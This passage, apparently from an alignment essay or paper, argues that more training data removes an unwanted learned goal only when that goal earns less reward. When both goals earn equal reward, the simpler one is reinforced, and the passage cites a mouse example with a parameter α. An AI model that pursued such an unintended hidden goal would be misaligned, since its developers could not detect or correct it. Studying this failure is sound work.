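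Even if all four premises held, more training data would help with part of the problem. If the unwanted goal earns less reward, a Bayesian learner will shift away from it given enough data. But if the two goals earn the same reward, more of the same data only strengthens the preference for the simpler one. Developers would then have to add situations in which the goals earn different rewards, as a positive α does for the mouse. They would first need to know what those situations are.
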